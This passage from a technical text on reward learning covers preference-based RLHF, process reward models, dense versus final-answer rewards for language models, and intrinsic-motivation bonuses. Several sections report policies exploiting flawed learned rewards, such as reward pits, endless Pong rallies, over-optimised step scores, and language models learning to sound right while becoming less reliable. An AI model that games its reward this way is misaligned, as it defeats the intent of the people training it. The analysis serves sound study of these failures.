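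Language models often wrote the demonstrations in this work. Li and colleagues trained on a dataset with model-written answers. Fanconi and colleagues used three datasets, and only the school mathematics one had solutions written by people, although doctors had checked the clinical solutions. A reward inferred from model-written text reflects what people want only to the extent that the text does.

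In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a reward function as program code from expert trajectories, then improve the code through evolutionary search until it accounts for the experts' behaviour. They report accurate rewards on simulated robots, grid-world instructions and Android phone tasks. A person can read and correct the resulting code, which none of the discriminators allowed.

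## Rewards learned from human comparisons

T-REX still needed recorded demonstrations for people to rank. In comparison-based methods, people compare the system's own attempts, so they only have to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. This helps with tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip.

### From choices between clips to a reward for each step

The method repeats four steps:

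1. The current policy makes some attempts at the task.
2. A person watches two short clips from these attempts and picks the better one.
3. A reward model, here a network that outputs a reward for each step, trains on all the choices so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's output, and its new attempts supply the next clips.

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. Then

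P(person picks clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths. Liu points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes, that only the difference between the paths' total rewards matters. If the totals are equal, each path has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the path with the higher total a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance.

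Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = −[μ₁ log P(clip 1) + μ₂ log P(clip 2)]

summed over all pairs. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked clip 1, (0, 1) if clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A choice that the model considered 90% likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it considered 10% likely adds 2.30.

Each label compares whole clips, but fitting the reward model produces a reward for every step because a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. Suppose the model starts at 0 everywhere, and a person prefers a clip of four dry cells to a clip of three dry cells and one wet one. The update pushes up the reward of every cell in the preferred clip and pushes down, by the same amount, the reward of every cell in the other. Dry cells get four pushes up and three down, so their reward rises slightly, while the wet cell gets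 only a push down. After many such labels, the model can score any step the policy takes, so the reward is dense even though nobody rated individual steps.

### A question about a route that nobody takes

On the walk to work, the recordings gave one equation for two weights, 2θ_step − θ_wet = 2.20, which left it open whether the walker likes or dislikes walking. A dry route of 8 steps would help settle this, but nobody demonstrates such a route while a dry one of 6 steps is open. An experimenter can still ask about it. Suppose people with the walker's tastes compare the 8-step dry route with Route A (4 steps, one of them wet), and 55% prefer the dry one. By the Bradley–Terry formula,

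8θ_step − (4θ_step + θ_wet) = 4θ_step − θ_wet = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Subtracting the first equation from this one gives 2θ_step = −2.00, so θ_step = −1 and θ_wet = −4.20. The walker prefers shorter paths but would take about four extra steps to avoid a wet cell.

The three pairs of weights in the earlier table predicted that 90%, 55% and 98% would choose the dry route, so almost any result would have ruled out at least one of them. The near-even split also helped show how much worse a wet cell is than four steps. If everyone had preferred the dry route, the experimenter would have learned only that a wet cell is worse. The calculation assumes that the 45% who disagreed did so exactly as the formula describes, and real people may not.

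### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Researchers had used comparisons before, mostly on small problems or with handpicked features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with deep networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. They saw less than 1% of the system's experience. The researchers usually trained three reward networks and averaged their outputs, and they asked about the pairs of clips for which the networks' predictions differed most. They also assumed one answer in ten was random, since people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious.

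On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human labels worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program produced by answering every question according to the true reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before something good. For a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this worked better than a similar bonus in the handwritten reward.

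The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. In Beam Rider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic labels came close to training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, training on synthetic labels never matched it. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. Human labels did best in Enduro, where random play rarely overtakes a car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the true score.

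In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. This task has no true reward to compare the result with. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the behaviour from videos. In the benchmark tasks, each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run.

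The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they collected all the labels at the start, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallied endlessly. The early clips had covered only part of what makes good play, and training exploited what they left out. On the robotics tasks, comparing single moments worked much worse than comparing clips. Choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some tasks.

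### Starting from demonstrations

People can only separate good attempts from bad ones if the system makes some of each. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores, early clips all look about equally bad. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore began with demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). The policy first learned to imitate an expert. People or a program then compared clips of its play, and the policy trained on a reward fitted to those comparisons. In one version, the researchers also paired early clips with clips from the expert and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which took no human time.

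The experiments covered nine games, with between about 1,100 and 6,800 labels each, mostly synthetic. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven games, and in Pong and Enduro it played better than people do. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which both need long exploration. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but it hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. In Private Eye, the comparisons badly damaged a policy learned by imitation unless the automatic labels were added too.

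Human labels led to clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labellers tried to help by preferring clips in which the system seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", the researchers' term for places where the policy could repeat a fruitless movement for reward. People made the same mistake with handwritten hints in the hunger-and-thirst grid. Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three games the new policies exploited loopholes and did much worse than the originals, whose reward models had kept receiving new synthetic labels throughout training.

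### Exploring before the first question

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses the same problem of uninformative early clips, but without using demonstrations. The system first explores on its own, with an intrinsic reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited, so it earns the most for reaching states unlike any it has seen before. Comparisons begin only after 10,000 steps, when the system has a varied set of movements to show in the clips.

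PEBBLE also makes more use of each label. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from the latest attempts and discard older ones, whose rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps every attempt and recomputes their rewards after each update of the reward model. Recomputing the rewards significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task, and the early exploration improved it further.

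PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks with 1,400 synthetic labels. A reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. When the researchers did the labelling, PEBBLE taught a one-legged robot to backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900 four years earlier. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, and both teams judged the backflips by eye, so the drop from 900 to 50 is only a rough measure of progress.

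In another test, a simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it used both legs. The benchmark reward, like the driving rewards, had left out something that people noticed immediately.

### One score for a whole answer

Developers adapted the same loop to language models as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two complete answers to a prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model now scores the whole answer at once instead of adding up scores for single steps. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which a final layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. For a 500-token answer,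 the reward is 0 for the first 499 tokens, and the last token receives the score.

The reward is therefore sparse again. Unlike a success flag, it can distinguish a fairly good answer from a poor one, but it does not show which part of the answer led to the score. Developers usually add a penalty at each token for moving away from the original model. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) note that this penalty does not show how to improve the score.

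### Labels on reasoning steps

One remedy is to judge the steps of an answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two types of reward model. An *outcome reward model* estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the solution. A *process reward model* estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

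In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make the labeling more useful, the researchers mainly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In a smaller simulated experiment, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

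The score of a solution was the probability that every step was correct, computed as the product of the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25. Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent examination questions in mathematics and science, choosing from 100 solutions gave 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with an outcome model and 61.3% with a majority vote. The two large models had different training sets, but process labels also gave better results in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both kinds of label.

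Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning. Their results show that step labels help a reward model pick the best of several finished solutions, a task that doesn't involve training another model to maximize its scores. Uesato and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final performance on school mathematics.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests training on a process reward model by rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. Without discounting, the return is then the logarithm of the product of step probabilities used by Lightman and colleagues. The textbook warns that if the model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable. Adding step rewards also adds their errors. The survey *Reinforcement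 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a policy can exploit steps whose scores are too high, and that a method called PURE abandons the usual sum for this reason.

Labels from experts are expensive, so many researchers generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a language model finishes a solution several times from the same step, and the step's label is the fraction of those continuations that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 continuations from one step succeed, its label is 0.75. If only 2 of 8 succeed after the next step, that step probably made the solution worse. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per problem and 8 continuations from every step, so a problem with ten-step solutions would need 1,200 continuations.

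Unlike a human judgement, this label estimates how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, so a wrong step can get a high label if the model usually corrects it later. The label also works only when a program can check the final answer. That program then defines success for the dense reward, and human preferences affect the reward only through the choice of problems.

### Splitting the final score over tokens

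Another way to get a dense reward is to divide the score of an ordinary reward model among the tokens. Chan and colleagues use the attention weights in the model's last layer, which measure how much each token contributes to the internal state from which the model computes its score. The reward for token t is

r_t = α_t × (final score),

where the weights α_t add up to 1. If an answer scores 2.0 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, they receive 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. The weights come from a calculation that the reward model performs anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

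Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged. However, their potential depends on the finished answer, whereas Ng and colleagues' theorem requires a potential that assigns a number to each state, here the unfinished text. The optimal policy is still unchanged without discounting, because the shares given to an answer's tokens add up to its original score, so the ranking of answers stays the same. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings. Attention may not pick out the tokens that deserve the credit, since a model can attend to a word even if that word isn't good.

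*RED* (2024) instead scores the answer after every token and rewards the change:

r_t = score(text up to token t) − score(text up to token t − 1).

Partial scores of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 give rewards of 0.5, 1.0, −0.7 and 1.2, so the third token is penalised for making the answer worse. This fits the shaping theorem exactly, with the reward model's score of the unfinished text as the potential. The quality of the potential is again the weak point, because people compared finished answers and the reward model was not trained on fragments.

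### Rewards implicit in a trained model

A third method restores the sum that made comparisons produce step rewards for robots. It uses two copies of a language model, one of which, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π, trains on labels for whole answers, with the score

r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)],

where β is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score splits into one term per token:

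r_t = β log [π(token t) / π_ref(token t)].

Li and colleagues' token reward had the same form, with a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning as π_ref. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained its models only on whether final answers were correct, and used them to choose between solutions to mathematics problems. The models did better than the baselines and took much less effort to develop. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further, so either those labels were too noisy or the whole-answer labels already contained their useful information.

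The same log-ratio appears in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *RED* argues that DPO can therefore distribute credit over tokens implicitly. PRIME, a method for reinforcement learning, keeps retraining π on the policy's latest answers, labelled only as correct or incorrect, and adds the resulting token rewards to the final reward. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several related methods, including FreePRM, which estimates step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

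### Dense rewards against final-answer rewards

A dense reward gives more information about each attempt, so it should speed up learning. Some recent experiments support this. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model solved 33.1% of 1,319 school mathematics questions before training. Training on the outcome alone (the final answer) raised this to 53.8%, and training on process rewards alone raised it to 63.7%. Mixed rewards gave less consistent results. The model reached 61.1% with a reward that was nine-tenths process, but only 49.3% with one that was nine-tenths outcome, which was lower than with outcome alone.

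*FLARE* (2026) reports gains for programs that repair code over many steps. One version trained on whether the final code passed its tests, and the other also received a score for each step from a language model acting as judge. The version with step scores did better on all four benchmarks, by 2.80 percentage points on one of them. But the researchers combined the step scores into one value per attempt before updating the policy, so the gain came from a better-informed overall score, not from showing the policy which steps were good. Both versions had the same number of attempts, but this budget doesn't count the computation needed to run the judge.

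Other results are flat or negative. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models put the parts of a document back in order. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a handwritten reward with partial credit performed about the same as one that gave credit only for a perfect order. Training with the inferred token rewards of Fanconi and colleagues usually worked less well than training with a score on the last token.

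The most careful test so far, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also counts the tokens that dense rewards use. It compares several dense rewards with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on checked answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, eight in this study, and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's reward compares with the group average. If two of the eight answers are right, each token in those two gets about +1.7 and each token in the other six gets about −0.6, even if it belongs to a correct step.

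The main dense reward divided each answer into six segments. The model wrote four continuations from each of the five cuts between segments, and a segment's credit was the change in the share of continuations that succeeded. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dense reward led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations took 91% of all the tokens generated, so GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens the dense reward used for 50. With equal tokens, the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind GRPO in a first set of five runs and 14.9 points behind in twelve more.

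Continuations take less time than their token count suggests, because a computer can generate them in large batches and the model isn't trained on them. The researchers therefore also compared accuracy at equal training time. The table gives the difference from GRPO in percentage points. The *critic* in the last two rows is a small model that predicts the chance of success from the language model's internal state, without continuations.

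| Source of the dense signal | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction subtracted from final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

In a further test with longer answers, Singh and colleagues trained four continuation-based variants for as long as GRPO. None beat it. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the gap was within the noise. A large weight on the dense reward lowered performance by 12.4 points even when the number of updates was equal, although the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy over-optimising the reward.

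The updates from an implicit reward, used as a control, had no measurable relation to the direction that would raise accuracy (cosine −0.01, compared with 0.84 for the continuations). The control computed the log-ratio from the policy itself, whereas PRIME trains a separate copy on the correctness of answers, so this is not a fair test of PRIME.

The six models in the equal-compute comparisons had at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the dense-reward tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter model on short mathematics problems. In a separate sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense-reward setting beat the average gain from final-answer rewards. Only small pilots on another model, Phi-4, favoured dense rewards. VinePPO, an earlier method based on continuations, reportedly matched a standard algorithm's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It used nine continuations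 per step and models already fine-tuned for the task, and Singh and colleagues adapted only parts of its recipe. Their result also provides little evidence about a process reward model trained once on human labels, which needs no continuations during training. It does undermine comparisons that count only updates or attempts, and much of the evidence for dense rewards comes from such comparisons.

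*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that dense rewards should matter most when the starting model gives the right solution a probability near zero, because a reward for the final answer may then never provide a signal. In GRPO, for example, a group of eight wrong answers produces no update. But rewards based on continuations also fail on these problems, because every step gets a value of 0 if no continuation succeeds. Someone who understands the problem could still mark which steps make progress.

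## Rewards for novelty, surprise and control

A reward based on human comparisons or a check of the final answer can guide learning only if some attempts are better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches chambers for keys and treasure, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Until the first reward, every attempt scores the same. An intrinsic reward needs neither a score nor a human label, so it gives feedback in the meantime. The main kinds reward novelty (states the system has rarely seen), surprise (events it failed to predict) and control (states where its actions make a difference). Rewards for a language model's confidence in its own answers are also intrinsic, but they have little to do with exploration.

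### Novelty

The simplest novelty reward counts visits:

r = β / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including this one, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth β/2 and the hundredth β/10. In the corridor, a step into a new cell earns β and a step back into a cell visited once before earns 0.71β. A system that always took the step with the larger bonus would therefore reach a goal 40 cells away in 40 moves, whereas random steps take 1,640 on average.

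This bonus ignores what a cell contains, as the walk to work shows. Suppose a system has taken Route B (6 dry cells) 99 times and has never tried Route A (4 cells, one of them wet). Its next trip along Route B would earn β/10 per cell, or 0.6β in all, while the wet cell on Route A would earn β by itself. If the system always picks the route with the larger total bonus, it settles at about nine trips along Route B for every four along Route A, because 6/√N_B equals 4/√N_A when N_B is 2.25 times N_A. It favours Route B only because that route has more cells, and the ratio would be the same if the wet cell contained broken glass.

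Counting breaks down when states are images, since the exact same image rarely appears twice. One remedy is a *pseudo-count*, which infers how familiar an image is from how much a predictive model changes after seeing it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a simpler method, usually called RND:

1. Create a network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each image into a list of numbers.
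2. Train a second network, f̂, to output the same numbers as f on the images the system encounters.
3. Reward the system with the remaining error, ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖², where s′ is the state it has just reached.

Although the numbers have no meaning in themselves, a large error indicates an unfamiliar state, because f̂ is accurate only on images similar to those it has trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with varying amounts of another digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error was on new examples of that digit, much as a count bonus shrinks with each visit to a state.

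### Surprise and the noisy television

A surprise reward asks a network to predict what an action will lead to, and the reward is the error:

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ(s′) is a summary of the next image, called its features, and f(s, a) predicts those features from the current state s and action a. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) uses this kind of error to train systems in video games, and researchers often call it *curiosity*. Predicting raw pixels works badly because small irrelevant details can dominate the error. A common alternative is to learn φ by predicting the action from the images before and after it. The features then mostly describe things the system's actions affect, though they may miss something important that the system can't immediately influence.

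Rewarding surprise has a well-known flaw, because prediction error includes randomness that no amount of data can remove as well as uncertainty that more data would remove. For example, if a television shows a 0 or a 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A policy trained on prediction error can keep collecting this reward by watching the television.

*Disagreement* rewards only the first of these. Several models f₁, f₂, … predict the same outcome, and the reward is the variance of their predictions, Var_i[f_i(s, a)]. If three untrained models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the television, the variance is 0.06. Once trained on enough data, they all predict 0.5, and the reward falls to 0 even though every prediction is still wrong.

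A second solution is to reward improvement in the predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

If an update reduces the error on some event from 0.4 to 0.1, that event earns a reward of ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. Once the models have learned all they can about the television, the error is 0.25 both before and after an update, and the reward is 0. A separate network estimates the previous model's error, because comparing two individual predictions can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something. Hou and colleagues report that their method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on noisy Atari games than earlier methods. Their theorem proves that the reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero only when that gain is zero. This is weaker than their description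 of the reward as rising with the information gained. The theorem also assumes a simple form of noise.

How well a novelty reward works depends on what the television shows. The table gives the expected long-run results if each model learns as well as it can.

| Reward | Television with two pictures | Television that never repeats a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Fades with each viewing | Stays at β, as every picture is new |
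| RND | Fades once f̂ has learned both pictures | May stay high, as f̂ must cope with unseen pictures |
| Prediction error | Never fades | Never fades |
| Disagreement | Fades | Fades |
| Improvement in prediction | Fades | Fades |

RND copes with the two-picture television because f always gives the same output for the same picture, so f̂ has no randomness to predict. In practice, though, the reward can take a long time to fade. Hou and colleagues say that agents using methods based on estimating uncertainty eventually leave the television, but only after wasting many samples on it.

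### Control

*Empowerment* measures how much the system's choice of action affects what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A at random. The formula gives the most that knowing the action can reduce uncertainty about the next state S′. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the system can reach. The same formula works for sequences of actions.

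If the walker can also stand still, it has three possible next states at the fork, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Further along either route it has two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. A policy rewarded for empowerment would stay at the fork and never reach work, because entering one route means giving up the other.

*Skill discovery* uses mutual information differently. At the start of each attempt the system draws a random label z, and its policy depends on that label. A second network, q, tries to guess the label from the states the policy visits. The reward is

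r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the chance of drawing z. With two labels and both policies on Route B, q can only guess, and each step earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. If one label leads to Route A and the other to Route B, q soon guesses perfectly, and each step after the fork earns ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. The system learns both routes, including the wet one, because they are easy to tell apart. Somebody still has to choose between them. Yu and colleagues describe the benefit as faster adaptation when a new task arrives.

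### Games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained policies with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the score and the end-of-game signal, since the latter can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to get a high score.

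The policies scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features learned by predicting actions, and in 70% with features from an untrained random network. The appendix, which considers most of training, gives 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games the policies scored below it. In one of the more impressive results, a policy for Super Mario Bros. got through 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel.

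The researchers attribute this to game designers, who arrange for progress to lead to new things. In Breakout, hitting bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, and dying returns the player to a familiar one. But seeking surprise doesn't always raise the score. In Pong, rallies kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because a long rally produced as much surprise as a point. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but with an added curiosity reward, most learned to reach it every time. As predicted, adding a noisy television whose channel the agent could change drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal.

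For Montezuma's Revenge and five similar games, the RND experiments added the bonus to the game score. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | RND | Score only | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
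| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

According to Burda and colleagues, random network distillation (RND) was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It took almost two billion frames of play. A policy rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation did worse than one with no bonus, because it ran into a form of the noisy-television problem. The researchers had made the game repeat the previous action at random, so near a doorway no model could predict which room would come next, and the policy collected its bonus by going back and forth between two rooms.

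Once an RND agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. It also seldom finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. The last two doors require two keys, so the agent must save keys by leaving some easier doors shut, but the bonus for saving them was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them.

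### Mixing a bonus with a task reward

The usual mixture is a weighted sum,

r = r_task + β r_intrinsic.

Yu and colleagues write the weights as 1 − λ and λ, which gives the same optimal policies as weights of 1 and β if β = λ/(1 − λ). The weight is hard to set. In a side experiment with five Atari games, Burda and colleagues gave the score a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01, without tuning. Average scores rose in four games, but with three runs each, the researchers saw no large difference overall.

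The score and the bonus may also need different treatment. In the RND experiments, the bonus return continued past the end of a game, so a risky jump towards an unseen room was still worth trying. The score return stopped there, because otherwise a policy could repeatedly collect an early reward and die. The researchers estimated each return separately and added the estimates. They also used different discount factors. Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 helped a great deal, but raising the bonus's as well hurt performance.

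A bonus that never fades can change the optimal policy. Suppose the two-picture television is in cell 0 of the corridor and reaching cell 4 earns the usual reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching the television forever earns 0.25β / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5β, which is more than the 0.73 from the direct route if β is above 0.29. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.04. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this bias and gives the bonus a weight that can shrink over training. Once the weight reaches zero, only the task reward is left. But if the weight shrinks before the system has found the goal, the original problem returns, and nobody knows in advance how long the search will take.

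*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a lasting bonus leads to the worst possible result. The system has to pass through an intermediate state, at a cost of 1, to reach a goal worth M, and then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 100 and a round trip takes about 100 steps, the trip averages about 1 per step. If the intermediate state is then given a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever appears to earn 5 per step but actually loses 1 per step. The paper's theorem is about rewarding states for what they lead to, so it does not directly cover novelty. A count bonus would avoid this particular problem because it fades with repeated visits.

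### Intrinsic motivation as shaping

Potential-based shaping adds hints without changing the optimal policy, but its potential depends only on the current state, so it can't capture novelty, which depends on everything the system has seen before. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore treat learning as a task whose state includes the system's full observation history. This state's value has two parts. The *value of information* is the extra return that the best learner can expect because of what it has seen, and the *value of opportunity* is what its current position would be worth given only its initial beliefs. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value of information because it narrows the search, but watching television has none if nothing on it helps with the task.

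The bonus then takes the familiar form, with a potential that depends on the history:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

Lidayan and colleagues prove two results. In meta-learning, which optimises a learning algorithm, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged, whatever the task, if and only if it has this form. The second result, for ordinary training, also requires that φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit. Then, late enough in training, any policy that is optimal for the mixed reward is within any chosen margin of optimal for the task. This is because the bonuses within an attempt cancel, except for a term that depends on φ at the end. Since φ can only rise and has a limit, eventually no policy can gain much by raising it further.

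One example has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. Let φ be the number of different levers tried so far, and let γ be 0.9. Once the system has tried k levers, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k, and pulling an old one gives 0.9k − k. The bonus for a new lever is therefore always 0.9 higher. After the system has tried all 100, every pull gets the same bonus of −10, so only the task reward separates the levers. In the experiment, this bonus led the system to try more levers and still let it settle on the one that gives a reward. A bonus for varied recent pulls kept it switching between levers.

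They also tested Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to get out of a valley. A direct reward for distance from the bottom taught policies to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning. The best choice was a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training, which helped the car reach the goal sooner without reward hacking.

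Curiosity doesn't meet the conditions, since prediction error can go up or down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into two parts. The first rewards increases in the best accuracy achieved so far on a fixed set of events, which watching television can't raise indefinitely. The second uses a fixed model's error as an ordinary potential. Their guarantee doesn't cover how soon the bonus will stop mattering.

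### A dense reward from a sparse one

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, use the sparse reward in place of a human judge. Their method, SORS, ranks the system's attempts by their sparse return, fits a reward for each step to those rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the policy on the fitted reward. It then ranks the new attempts and fits the reward again. In the corridor, an attempt that reaches cell 4 ranks above one that shuttles between cells 0 and 1, so the fit raises the reward of cells 2 and 3. If the policy then starts shuttling between cells 2 and 3, those attempts rank below the successful one, and the next fit corrects the reward.

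Memarian and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order and actions have predictable results. This may not hold when results depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, and the fitted reward keeps their order but gives them 0, 6 and 10. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes averages 5 under both rewards, so it is better than the middle outcome under the true reward but worse under the fitted one.

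The SORS experiments used six simulated walking and swimming tasks in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. SORS learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the delayed reward in all six tasks. In five, it did about as well as training on the original dense reward, or better. These tasks are much easier than Montezuma's Revenge, because a total every 20 steps lets SORS rank even poor attempts. SORS can't rank attempts that all score zero, so it needs some other way of finding the first success.

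### Rewards or aids to finding them

A reward inferred from demonstrations or comparisons is supposed to be reusable, so that someone can train a new policy on it and hope for the same behaviour. A novelty bonus cannot be reused this way. If someone froze the visit counts at the end of a run and trained a new policy on them, the new policy would earn the least on the routes the first one used most, and the most in places the first one never visited. The same is true of prediction error, except for the part caused by noise. Novelty bonuses and prediction error are better thought of as aids to finding reward, as in PEBBLE, where a novelty reward produced varied movements for people to compare.

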